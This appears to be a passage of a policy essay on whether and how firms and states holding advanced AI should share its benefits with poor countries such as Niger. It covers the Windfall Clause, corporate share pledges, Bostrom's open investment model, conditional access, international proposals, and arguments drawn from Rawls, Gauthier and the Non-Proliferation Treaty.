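Poor countries could still gain a great deal from AI. In an economic model published by the funder Coefficient Giving, late adoption leaves average incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay, and each year of faster adoption is worth about $42.6 trillion to lagging economies. Free, downloadable AI models would help, but running them takes computers and electricity, and most people in Niger have no electricity at home.

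Almost none of that gain would go to a holder that helped Niger, so the prudential case for sharing with Niger is already weak with today's AI. A self-interested holder still has reason to share defensive tools with Niger, but little reason to help it become rich.

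## Do the arguments change when the holders are firms?

Private companies build nearly all advanced AI, and they need things from other people that governments don't need. A government may gain nothing by helping Niger, but an AI company can profit from selling there if customers pay more than it costs to run the model.

### What a firm depends on

An AI company needs customers, investors to pay for its data centres, and staff who could leave for a rival. It can't defend itself by force, and it has to obey its host government, as Anthropic did in June 2026. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) points out that the US government has great control over defence companies such as Lockheed Martin without owning them. It is their main customer, and it can make them fill its orders first. He thinks AI companies may be at greater risk of nationalisation than defence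 companies, because they could make enormous profits while employing few people and being blamed for lost jobs.

More people therefore have leverage over a firm than over a state with the same AI. But most of these people live in rich countries, and a foreigner who neither buys from the firm nor invests in it has almost no leverage.

Advanced AI could free a firm from this dependence by doing the work of its staff and earning so much that the firm needed no new investors. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build superintelligent AI might be able to automate nearly the whole economy and quickly build its own army, though it calls this speculative. A government that expected this would have a strong reason to take over the firm first.

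A firm might stop needing customers much sooner. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine predict that AI companies will sell AI to every industry and also try to take over those industries themselves. Computing power that serves customers can't also run a firm's own projects. If a month of it would bring in $3 billion from customers, or $2 billion in value from faster research, the firm will sell it to customers. If better AI raises the value of the research to $5 billion, the firm will keep its best system for internal use unless customers pay more.

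### Reasons to share and reasons to withhold

The simplest reason for a firm to widen access is revenue. Dennis and colleagues add that sharing AI in poorer countries now may create future customers. Firms also want to avoid regulation and nationalisation. In June 2026, President Trump was exploring a government stake in American AI companies (Hale 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). In October, the leading companies were setting up a national system to govern themselves (VandeHei and Allen 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*). Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be offering to share their wealth as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. If so, the two companies have most reason to please American voters.

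Firms have reasons to withhold AI too. Criminals may misuse it, and rivals may copy it by training their own models on its answers. A firm can also keep a better model to itself to get ahead of its competitors. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 only to trusted organisations, which let it sell widely while limiting the most dangerous uses. This also meant that a company decided which foreign hospitals and banks to trust.

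Firms can use the risk of misuse as an excuse to protect their profits, and keeping a harmless invention secret can lead to many deaths. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s. They kept the design secret for more than three generations to protect their business, while mothers and babies died in births where forceps could have helped. By contrast, Volvo let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt without paying royalties in 1959. The belt has saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

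### The Windfall Clause

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. The share would rise with a company's profits as a percentage of world output, much as income tax rates rise with income. In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion.

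| Part of profit, as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this band | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The company would give away just under 10% of its profit. Shared equally among 10 billion people, the money would come to about $49 each per year. If it all went to 700 million people in extreme poverty, each would get almost $700 a year, which could change their lives. The clause would therefore do much more to relieve poverty than to narrow the gap between the company's owners and everyone else.

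A company might sign because the promise costs little while a windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed a 1% chance of a windfall and put the expected cost at about $650 million in present value, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. If the chance rose to 10%, the cost would be ten times as high. A company therefore has less reason to sign as a windfall becomes more likely.

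O'Keefe and colleagues also hoped that payments to people who lose their jobs would make a political backlash less likely. They accepted that taxation might be better overall, since elected governments would decide how to spend the money. But a company can sign without waiting for a political majority, and its money can cross borders more easily than tax revenue can. They also worried that companies would find loopholes or break the promise.

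It is less clear that the clause would make a race to build AI safer. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), rivals who will share the gains equally no longer have a reason to deploy AI too early, and the paper suggests a windfall clause to achieve this. But O'Keefe and colleagues' clause would pay the public, not the losing company, and in their example it takes far less than half of the profit, so companies would still have a lot to fear from losing.

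### What companies have promised since

No leading AI company appears to have adopted the Windfall Clause, though its supporters have continued to work on it. *England & Wales & Windfalls* advises on drafting such a clause under English law, and warns that loudly urging other developers to sign could break competition law. The Future of Life Institute describes a proposed Windfall Trust, a fund in which everyone on earth would have a share.

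OpenAI came closest to a windfall clause. When it set up a for-profit company in 2019, it capped investors' returns at up to 100 times what they put in, and the rest was to go to its nonprofit parent. Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that if it succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value would go back to the world (Obsolete, *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*). OpenAI removed the caps when it restructured in October 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said they made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate (Obsolete, *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*).

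The nonprofit instead received 26% of the company, a stake that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. Nolan (2025) reported that the nonprofit had committed $25 billion to health research and to helping society cope with AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, objected that the nonprofit had previously been entitled to most of the profits of a company worth well over $500 billion. The fixed stake pays out even if OpenAI is only moderately successful, whereas the caps might then have left the nonprofit with little. But if profits are enormous, as the caps were meant to allow for, the stake pays much less than the nonprofit would have received under the caps.

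Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund if its stockholders approved. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, noted that the company had said little about who would benefit. Investors had valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion earlier in the year, which would make the 5% worth nearly $50 billion. If a company paid out all its profits, the Windfall Clause would yield more than a 5% stake only once annual profits exceeded about 1.3% of world output.

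Other offers leave foreigners out. OpenAI has reportedly proposed giving the US government 1% to 5% of its shares for a fund that would pay American citizens, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Elon Musk promised every child in America one share in SpaceX, which owns an AI business, as The National reported in *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). These offers fit a prudential motive better than they fit any argument for a universal claim.

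### Can people buy their way in?

Bostrom proposes that people everywhere be able to buy shares in the companies that develop advanced AI. In his "open global investment" model, private companies would build the AI under rules set by their host government, which would promise not to seize the companies or force foreign shareholders to sell. Foreign governments could invest too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Some shares could carry more votes than others, and those with the most votes could be reserved for founders or for citizens of countries that accept rules on responsible AI.

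He calls the model "basically the status quo", since investors can already buy shares in several leading AI companies. He argues that wide ownership would give powerful people a reason to oppose nationalisation and would give rival countries less reason to race or resort to sabotage. He accepts that a country such as China might continue its own projects anyway, because the United States could still refuse to sell it the best AI.

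Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but he compares this with a project owned by the US government, in which 95.8% of the world's people would have no share at all. He measures the inequality of each option with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. It is roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership, and would be 0.96 for a national project in which Americans had equal shares and foreigners had none.

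This is a better answer to a French investor than to a farmer in Niger with no savings, who would own nothing under either arrangement. A poor American would do worse under Bostrom's model, because she would have no share, whereas the national project would give her an equal one. The Gini coefficient measures inequality across the whole world, so it can fall without the poorest people gaining anything.

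Another problem is that if investors already expect high profits, share prices will reflect them, and buyers will on average get only a normal return. Shares can protect people against being left behind if AI does better than the market expects, but anyone entitled to part of the proceeds as a matter of justice shouldn't have to buy that part.

Bostrom replies that governments and charities could buy shares for the poor, and that taxes on AI profits would pay for public services. Norway could do this, because its national wealth fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Niger's government has far less to invest, so its people would depend on donated shares. Ownership also doesn't guarantee access. A French shareholder in Anthropic would have lost access to Fable 5 in June like everyone else in France.

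### The vote as a binding promise

Elites have sometimes shared power with people who owned almost nothing. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites in Britain and several other European countries extended the vote mainly to prevent revolution. The elites could have offered money instead, but the poor had no reason to believe the payments would continue once the danger had passed. The vote let the poor secure those payments themselves.

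In a simplified example of their model, the poor receive 1 unit a year if the rich share nothing and 2 if they share. A revolution would give the poor 1.6 a year from then on, because fighting destroys part of the country's wealth, but they are able to revolt only in some years. Without the vote, they receive 2 only in those years. If they can revolt in one year out of five, they can expect an average of about 1.2, so they do better to revolt while they can, unless the rich give them the vote and with it 2 units every year. If they can revolt in four years out of five, they can expect 1.8 without the vote, so payments alone are enough to prevent a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party of the time, created a welfare state.

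A company's promise to share its profits is like the payments, because the company can withdraw it when circumstances change. OpenAI's profit cap, for example, lasted six years. Shares that the company can't take back are more like the vote, especially if they carry voting rights.

Other historians and economists dispute this explanation. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage?*, argue that elites could gain from a wider vote even without a threat, because politicians would then compete by offering useful public programmes instead of favours to a few rich people. Przeworski cites their finding that widening the vote in England led to little redistribution, and a study of twelve European countries that found it had no effect on the size of government. But *Conquered or Granted?*, a worldwide statistical study, strongly supports the idea that elites gave poorer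 men the vote in response to revolutionary threats. It found that women more often gained the vote because politicians hoped to win elections. Fear was probably a major reason elites shared power with the poor, but elites have also shared power for other reasons.

### If elites no longer need workers

Drago and Laine fear that AI will remove much of ordinary people's leverage. Governments build schools and companies pay good salaries partly because productive workers make them richer. If AI does the work, that reason disappears. They compare this to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people because the money comes from the resource instead of from people's work. AI could also replace soldiers and officials, whose cooperation rulers now need to put down a revolt.

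One objection is that people will always want humans to do some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine reply that parents may want human teachers, but governments will have less reason to pay for schools. Another objection is that companies need customers with money to spend. The two reply that companies could trade with one another and with a few rich owners.

The comparison with oil also has exceptions. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, and each had a single autocratic ruler for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its people have benefited greatly. Drago and Laine accept these cases but think few countries can copy Norway. The exceptions suggest that good institutions can protect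 people who have lost their economic leverage, if the institutions are already in place.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) similarly notes that people will still be able to vote and to regulate AI. Acemoglu and Robinson's model supports this only because they assume that elites can't take the vote back, and they acknowledge that coups happen. Even so, American workers would still have a way to claim part of the profits after AI replaced them. People in Niger can't vote in the United States, so they wouldn't have that protection.

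### Do firms owe anything directly?

Perhaps companies should obey the law, pay their taxes and leave justice to governments. Voters can remove a government that spends money badly, but not the managers of a company's charitable fund. Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that Anthropic should avoid the "arrogance" of earlier technology magnates who thought their business skills made them wise donors.

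This is a good argument for taxing companies at home, but it does little for foreigners. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) argues that the country that hosts or taxes an AI company may not have the only legitimate claim to its profits, because workers, data and materials from many countries may have helped produce them. If all duties of justice went through states, people in Niger would have to rely on an American government that doesn't answer to them.

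Companies have some duties whatever governments do. A company must not injure the miners who supply it, for example, and must pay for work it had no right to take. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that people hold human rights against corporations as well as states, although they acknowledge doubts about whether technology developers must provide what those rights require. The Chamberlens broke no law by hiding their forceps, but it is hard to believe they did nothing wrong when sharing the design could have saved many lives.

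Managers may object that they have no right to give away their shareholders' money. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that American courts give managers wide freedom to donate if they reasonably expect the company to benefit. On this defence, managers are allowed to give but don't have to. Because it depends on the company's interests, it is weakest for gifts to people who can do nothing in return.

Competition limits what one company can reasonably owe. If Anthropic gave away half of its profits and its rivals gave nothing, it might fall behind and have little left to give. A duty to share that much is more reasonable if it applies to all companies, which would require a law or an international agreement. But a company can sell cheaply in poor countries, or publish a harmless medical discovery, without waiting for its rivals.

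A company is also responsible only for what it controls. Foreign customers who lost access in June had a complaint against Washington, not Anthropic. But if Anthropic had set a price that few people in Niger could pay, those who couldn't pay it would have had a complaint against Anthropic.

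## What would each argument put into an international agreement?

An international agreement could make every leading AI company share on the same terms, so that none fell behind by sharing. Governments might sign it for different reasons, and its terms would depend on which reasons prevailed. The table shows what an agreement would contain if its drafters cared only about justice, only about preventing a common danger, or only about the holders' interests.

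| | Justice | Common danger | Holders' self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is included | Everyone, useful to holders or not | Countries where someone could build, steal or run a dangerous system, and those that need help with defence | Countries that holders need or fear |
| What holders share | Mostly proceeds and useful services, plus secure access for countries that depend on it | Safety methods, defensive tools, and whatever persuades others to accept the rules | Whatever costs them least or ties others to them, such as access they can withdraw |
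| How much | At least enough for a decent life, and more if justice limits inequality | The amount that makes disaster least likely | The least that keeps others cooperative |
| On what conditions | Only those that prevent harm or help the benefits reach people | Safety rules and inspections, for holders too | Any that benefit the holders, such as better trade terms |
| Who decides | A body in which excluded countries have a real say | Experts and inspectors whom all sides trust | The holders |
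| When duties end | When everyone has enough, or only when unjust inequality ends | When the danger passes, or when sharing starts to increase it | When holders no longer need or fear the others |

Each argument would lead to different terms for China, France and Niger. An agreement against a common danger would be mainly a bargain with China, which can build dangerous systems. France would get common safety rules, and Niger would get help with detecting outbreaks of disease. An agreement based on self-interest would reassure China, keep France supplied as a valued customer, and give Niger little beyond the same help. An agreement based on justice would give Niger priority and require China to contribute, because Chinese companies hold advanced AI too. France would get protection against another sudden cut-off, but its claim to a share of the proceeds would remain disputed.

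All three agreements would give poor countries some defensive tools, so governments could start there without first agreeing on why. Dennis and colleagues suggest starting immediately with digital infrastructure in poorer countries and single-purpose AI applications, such as those for health care or farming, because these carry little risk. Governments are more likely to disagree over anything more valuable or dangerous.

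### Money, machines or models?

Dennis and colleagues compare many ways of sharing resources, access and money. The options differ in how easily someone could misuse what is shared and in whether the holder can take it back.

| What the holder shares | Danger of misuse | Can the holder take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | None directly, though recipients could buy chips with it | No, but it can stop future payments |
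| An application for a single purpose | Usually small | Yes, if it runs on the holder's computers |
| An online service with safeguards | Some users may get round the safeguards | Yes |
| Rented computing power | Users could train or run dangerous models unless the provider checks | Yes |
| Chips | Users could do the same with fewer checks | No |
| A downloadable model | Users could remove the safeguards | No |

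Of the options that best prevent misuse, money is the only one the holder can't take back. A payment can't help anyone design a pathogen, and if the recipient tries to buy advanced chips with it, the seller can make the same checks as for any other buyer. The danger of misuse therefore doesn't justify the holder keeping all the proceeds.

However, money doesn't guarantee access. French customers lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 even though they could afford it. It is also unclear whom to pay. Governments may waste or steal the money, but if a fund pays people directly, outsiders decide how to distribute large sums inside another country.

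Chips and models can also do little good without engineers, data and internet access, and about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet connection. In early 2025, a year's ChatGPT subscription at $20 a month cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries. AI companies could charge less there, as streaming services do, but customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price.

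Dennis and colleagues identify five general difficulties with benefit sharing. One is that it may be unnecessary, because markets already spread AI quickly and the price of using a given model tends to fall. That would reduce how much help justice requires, but markets don't protect a country if its supplier's government blocks sales.

Benefit sharing may also be politically impossible, since voters and shareholders would have to give up money for foreigners. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, but only five of 31 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, exceeded that target in 2023. Sharing capable systems may also make misuse more likely and bring more competitors into a race. Holders of advanced AI may refuse to share anything that gives them a strategic advantage, so agreement could be hardest to reach when AI matters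 most. They may also use the benefits they share to coerce the countries that receive them.

### Is conditional access a fair exchange?

The danger of coercion is greatest when holders attach conditions. Many proposals would give a country benefits only if it accepted safety rules. Suppose the benefits are worth 30 to the country, and it loses 10 by paying for inspections and abandoning some projects as the rules require. Signing then leaves it 20 better off. If the holder owed it nothing to begin with, this looks like a fair exchange.

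Now suppose the holder already owed the country benefits worth 25. The country is still better off signing than refusing and getting nothing, but it ends up with 20, 5 less than it was owed. The holder has demanded something in return for benefits it should have given freely. An employer would do the same by paying last month's wages only to staff who agreed to work on Sunday. The staff might all accept, but the offer would still be unfair. A just holder would give the country the 25 unconditionally and then offer something extra, worth more than 10, for accepting the rules.

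Whether conditional access is fair depends on what the holder already owed. If justice is only mutual advantage, the bargain is fair whenever both sides gain. But if poor countries have a claim to the benefits of AI, the holder may be demanding something in return for what already belongs to them.

Even a country with a claim may have to accept some conditions. A car's owner still needs a licence to drive it on public roads, and a country that receives a powerful model can reasonably be asked to protect it from theft. That condition protects other people from the model. Dennis and colleagues also mention conditions that protect the supplier's business, such as a ban on developing competing models or a duty to use only the supplier's cloud services. Those conditions are much harder to justify when the holder already owes the benefits.

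Safety rules become harder to justify when a holder attaches them to unrelated benefits. It may refuse to give a careless government a powerful model, but it would need a better reason to withhold a cheap medicine that AI helped to discover. Penalties are also hard to justify if, when a dictator breaks the rules, the holder switches off the AI in his country's clinics, because patients then suffer for a decision they couldn't control. An agreement could protect basic services and make only the government's access to advanced systems conditional. This would weaken the penalty, so someone concerned only with preventing a catastrophe might reject the compromise.

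Dennis and colleagues warn that a holder could also restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then lift the restrictions in return for concessions. In June 2026, for example, Washington could have demanded better trade terms from its allies before restoring their access to Fable 5. The allies would have been better off than with no access, but they would have made concessions to regain something their companies could buy freely a few days earlier.

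Anyone who wants conditions in order to prevent a common danger should care most about whether the conditions work. Holders run the most capable systems, so they are the most likely source of a catastrophe, and rules that bind only the recipients would not cover them. A rule that holders also accept is easier to defend as a safety measure than one they impose only on others.

### What would the main proposals offer countries without leverage?

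**A buyers' partnership.** In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues suggested a Frontier AI Collaborative, in which governments and companies would jointly acquire or develop advanced AI and distribute it. One model is Gavi, an alliance that negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for poor countries. The Collaborative could set fair prices, adapt AI to neglected languages, and pay for the training and infrastructure people need to use it. Some of these researchers worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which might sell to such a body.

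Ho and colleagues also suggested, more speculatively, rewarding countries with membership if they regulate AI strictly or limit its military use. That could conflict with helping those in greatest need. To encourage good regulation, the Collaborative should start with countries that could build something dangerous, rather than with very poor countries like Niger, whose AI laws hardly affect anyone else. It might also have to exclude states that are likely to use AI for war, and their citizens would then lose the benefits.

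The Collaborative would offer a lot to countries without leverage if it chose them by need. But Ho and colleagues doubt whether it would help poor people more than other kinds of aid, because lack of access is only one of the obstacles poor people face.

The same paper proposes an organisation to set safety standards and suggests that countries could refuse to import AI from places it had not certified. Countries already close their airspace to flights from states that lack certification from the UN's aviation agency. Import restrictions would put strong pressure on countries that sell AI and almost none on countries that only use it, so they would protect Niger but offer it nothing more.

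**A single laboratory for the world.** Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, made the much more drastic proposal that one international facility be the only place allowed to develop advanced AI. Member countries would ban all other training that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. They would share the benefits equitably among themselves and stop selling advanced chips to countries that stayed out. The first benefits would probably be scientific discoveries, such as new medicines, which cost little to share with one more country.

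In principle, this is the best offer for a country without leverage. Niger would give up only the right to train models it can't afford to train, and would gain a share of the benefits and some influence. Other countries would even have some reason to want its signature, because a company trying to escape the ban might build a data centre in any country that had not signed.

Hausenloy and colleagues don't say how they would calculate an equitable share. They want broad participation in the ban but, for security, limited participation in the most advanced research. The facility would have a monopoly, so whoever controlled it could dominate every other member. Small countries would need voting rights and a court that the largest members couldn't overrule. Hausenloy and colleagues don't address whether governments would agree to any of this. The United States and China would have to give up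 the independent development that now makes them powerful.

**A treaty to pause dangerous projects.** Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommended a "conditional AI safety treaty". The condition concerns the development of AI, not access to it. Developers of models above a computing threshold would have to undergo audits of their models, security and management. If public AI safety institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make the developer pause. International laboratories, such as MAGIC, would have to follow the same rules.

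This treaty is almost entirely about preventing a common danger. Scholefield and colleagues exclude global inequality from their paper's scope. They discuss benefit sharing as a way to attract signatories but don't include it in the terms they recommend. The United States and China would have to join for the treaty to be effective, while Niger's signature would matter much less.

People in Niger could still gain a great deal, because an AI catastrophe that began in California or Beijing might reach them too. But the treaty would give them no money or access, and little say in judging whether a model was safe enough. The safety institutes, most of which are in rich countries, would make that judgment. France has one, so it would have more influence than Niger even without leading in AI.

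**A fund for basic capacity.** A proposal by the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, fits the justice model better. His *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sets out plans for a Global Fund for AI, which would start with $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, the fund would help the least prepared countries acquire basic computing power, data and skills, and learn to adapt existing models. Guterres reported that 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024, and that 48 vulnerable countries might miss out on other recently announced funding.

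The fund would choose countries by need, and its steering committee would include representatives of the recipients as well as donors and UN bodies. It could make payments depend on results, such as writing a national AI strategy. But Guterres proposed voluntary contributions, so a poor country couldn't claim the money as a right. The fund would close once it reached its goals. Quoting an earlier UN advisory body, he said these were to "put a floor under the AI divide", which fits the view that everyone should have enough. The fund wouldn't help France or satisfy someone who objects to the gap above that floor.

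The sums are small, too. Three billion dollars is a little over $4 for each person in extreme poverty, compared with almost $700 a year in O'Keefe and colleagues' example of the Windfall Clause. One of Guterres's funding ideas is for technology companies to donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion this way would require $6 trillion in transactions at the higher rate or $30 trillion at the lower one.

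### Where does diplomacy stand in late 2026?

So far, governments have mostly held talks and made voluntary offers. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres called for $3 billion for the fund. UN News (2026) reported that he gave several kinds of reason in the same speech. He objected to leaving the future of AI to a few countries or "the whims of a few billionaires", which is a claim to a say. He said the money was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, which resembles the argument from beneficence. He also told AI companies that they would benefit from spreading AI more widely, which is a prudential reason.

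The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United Nations (2026) described it as a place to discuss cooperation and exchange good practice, so it was not meant to negotiate a treaty. In his opening speech, quoted in UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*, Guterres complained of an experiment on whole societies "without a plan, and without consent". His objection to the lack of a plan is about safety, but his objection to the lack of consent is about justice and would remain even if the experiment turned out well.

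The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, reported agreement in much more cautious terms. Their summary, which appears in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists four points:

- AI could do much for development if countries build the capacity to use it as well as gaining access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills call for investment and cooperation.
- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children.
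- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The co-chairs called investment "essential" but did not say who had a duty to provide it. Their point about human rights comes closest to a claim of justice, but it mainly concerns protection from harm rather than a share of the proceeds. Holders of advanced AI could have accepted the summary whether they were motivated by generosity, fear or the search for customers.

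Later in July, Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for the fund. By then, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN network to share AI expertise, according to the Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*.

China and the United States are also making offers. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reported that China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization started in July with 29 signatory countries. China's earlier Global AI Governance Initiative promised poorer countries help with AI infrastructure and access to AI products. Its language of "shared benefits" sounds like an appeal to justice, but Dennis and colleagues note that such promises can also win diplomatic support.

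American officials have been more open about their motives. Dennis and colleagues report that members of the Trump administration wanted to promote American AI abroad to limit rivals' influence in emerging markets. Public funding has sometimes been tiny. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US export bank approved nearly $8 million to help other countries buy American AI.

Poor countries may benefit from this rivalry whatever the motives behind it. A government that can turn to China if the United States cuts it off, or the other way round, is harder to coerce. But this protection lasts only while the two compete and neither requires its customers to avoid the other.

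The two powers have also begun talking to each other. Axios reported in September 2026 that they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Donald Trump, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. These steps address dangers to both countries and perhaps to everyone, but they include no promise to give other countries access to AI or a share of the income from it.

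On 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to start talks on a global framework for managing AI's risks. He said that AI was causing "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that he also called for independent oversight and argued that countries exposed to AI should have a say in decisions about it. His position combines concern about a common danger with a claim of justice. That claim doesn't depend on leverage, because a country that can't build or threaten anything still bears the risk. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so it will be up to his successor to pursue the talks.

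## Would an agreement based on self-interest last?

Any agreement on AI that governments sign in the next few years will have to survive changes in their relative power. A country with advanced AI that shares access today because it needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips may need neither in fifteen years. It would then keep the agreement only if it had another reason to or could no longer leave.

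### Rawls on treaties and toleration

Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, called an agreement that rests only on the parties' interests a *modus vivendi*, Latin for a way of living. His example was a treaty between two states whose aims conflict. Sensible negotiators choose terms that neither state would gain by breaking, and make sure both know it. Each state then keeps the treaty out of self-interest, including its interest in a reputation for honouring treaties. But each is ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense if conditions change.

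Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century had this kind of truce. Both believed that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. They might tolerate each other while neither could win, but either would have stopped once it became dominant. Many believers today think their faith requires toleration, so they would keep tolerating others even as a large majority. Rawls used the term "overlapping consensus" for cases where people with different religions and philosophies all accept the same principles on moral grounds. He later described the result as stability "for the right reasons". To test for it, he asked whether each group would still support the principles if it became the strongest.

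A holder that shares AI with China only because China could attack its data centres fails this test, because it would stop sharing once the danger had gone. Rawls was writing about citizens of one democracy, but his later principles for relations between peoples include a duty to observe treaties, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A government that accepted this duty would keep to an agreement on AI even after the agreement had stopped being useful to it.

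Agreements based on self-interest can be more stable than Rawls's examples suggest. The political scientist Adam Przeworski argued that parties can accept losing an election even if they don't value democracy, because they have a chance of winning the next one and fighting the result would leave them worse off than accepting it. Countries that took turns leading in AI might keep an agreement for the same reason, but a country that expected to stay ahead permanently would not have that reason.

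### Masters and slaves

David Gauthier, who defended justice as mutual advantage, also thought that some bargains could not last. Chapter 7 of *Morals by Agreement* begins with a story about a society of masters and slaves. Force is expensive for the masters and painful for the slaves, so a master proposes that the masters put away their whips and the slaves serve voluntarily in return for somewhat better treatment. Both sides seem to gain, but once the slaves are free, they see no reason to go on serving.

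Suppose the slaves produce 100 units a year. The masters take 90 and spend 30 on guards, which leaves them with 60 and the slaves with 10. Under the deal, the masters dismiss the guards and the slaves hand over 75, so each side is 15 better off. But the slaves agreed to give up 75 only because the guards would otherwise have forced them to give up 90. With the guards gone, they can keep all 100. The blog post *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009) quotes Gauthier on such deals: "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply".

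The masters could threaten to bring back the guards. Torek (1994), in *Liberties, Not Rights*, explains how Gauthier answered a similar point from the economist James Buchanan. Gauthier held that the threat is unreal because a return to force would benefit nobody, and that people who pay off a predator invite others to prey on them before bargaining. This answer doesn't settle our example, because if the former slaves hand over nothing, the masters can get 60 by hiring the guards again. The threat is empty only if the masters can no longer use force, or if regaining that ability would cost too much.

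Gauthier's story therefore fits an AI holder better when its lead is shrinking than when it is growing. Suppose a country accepts harsh terms because only one supplier has the AI its hospitals need. If a free model of the same quality appears, the country has no more reason to keep those terms than the former slaves had to keep serving. But while the supplier has no competitor, it can switch off the service and lose almost nothing, so unfair terms may last a long time.

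Gauthier's rule against gaining at others' expense before bargaining begins would not prevent all harsh terms. Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints?*, notes that it allows a good deal of inequality. A more serious problem, identified by Hubin and Lambeth (1988) in *Providing for Rights*, is that the rule counts people as worse off only if they would fare better in the other party's absence. Hubin and Lambeth imagine a cruel slave owner whose only neighbour is even crueller and would own the slaves if he didn't. By Gauthier's measure, the owner does not make the slaves' lives worse. An American AI company could similarly excuse bad terms by arguing that its customers would otherwise depend on a harsher Chinese company, but those customers would still have good reason to leave when they could.

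### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is the best-known deal between states that hold a dangerous technology and states that don't. It recognised five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to inspections. In return, Article IV recognised their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and provided for "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for it. Article VI committed every member, including the five, to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

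Nearly all the members without nuclear weapons have kept their promise. South Africa dismantled six bombs and joined in 1991. But Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes while they were members, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, and Israel almost certainly has them.

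The five have a worse record. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly because the Cold War ended and Washington and Moscow made agreements with each other. But none of the five has given up its weapons, and China is building more. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. In 2017, 122 countries adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, partly out of frustration with Article VI, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

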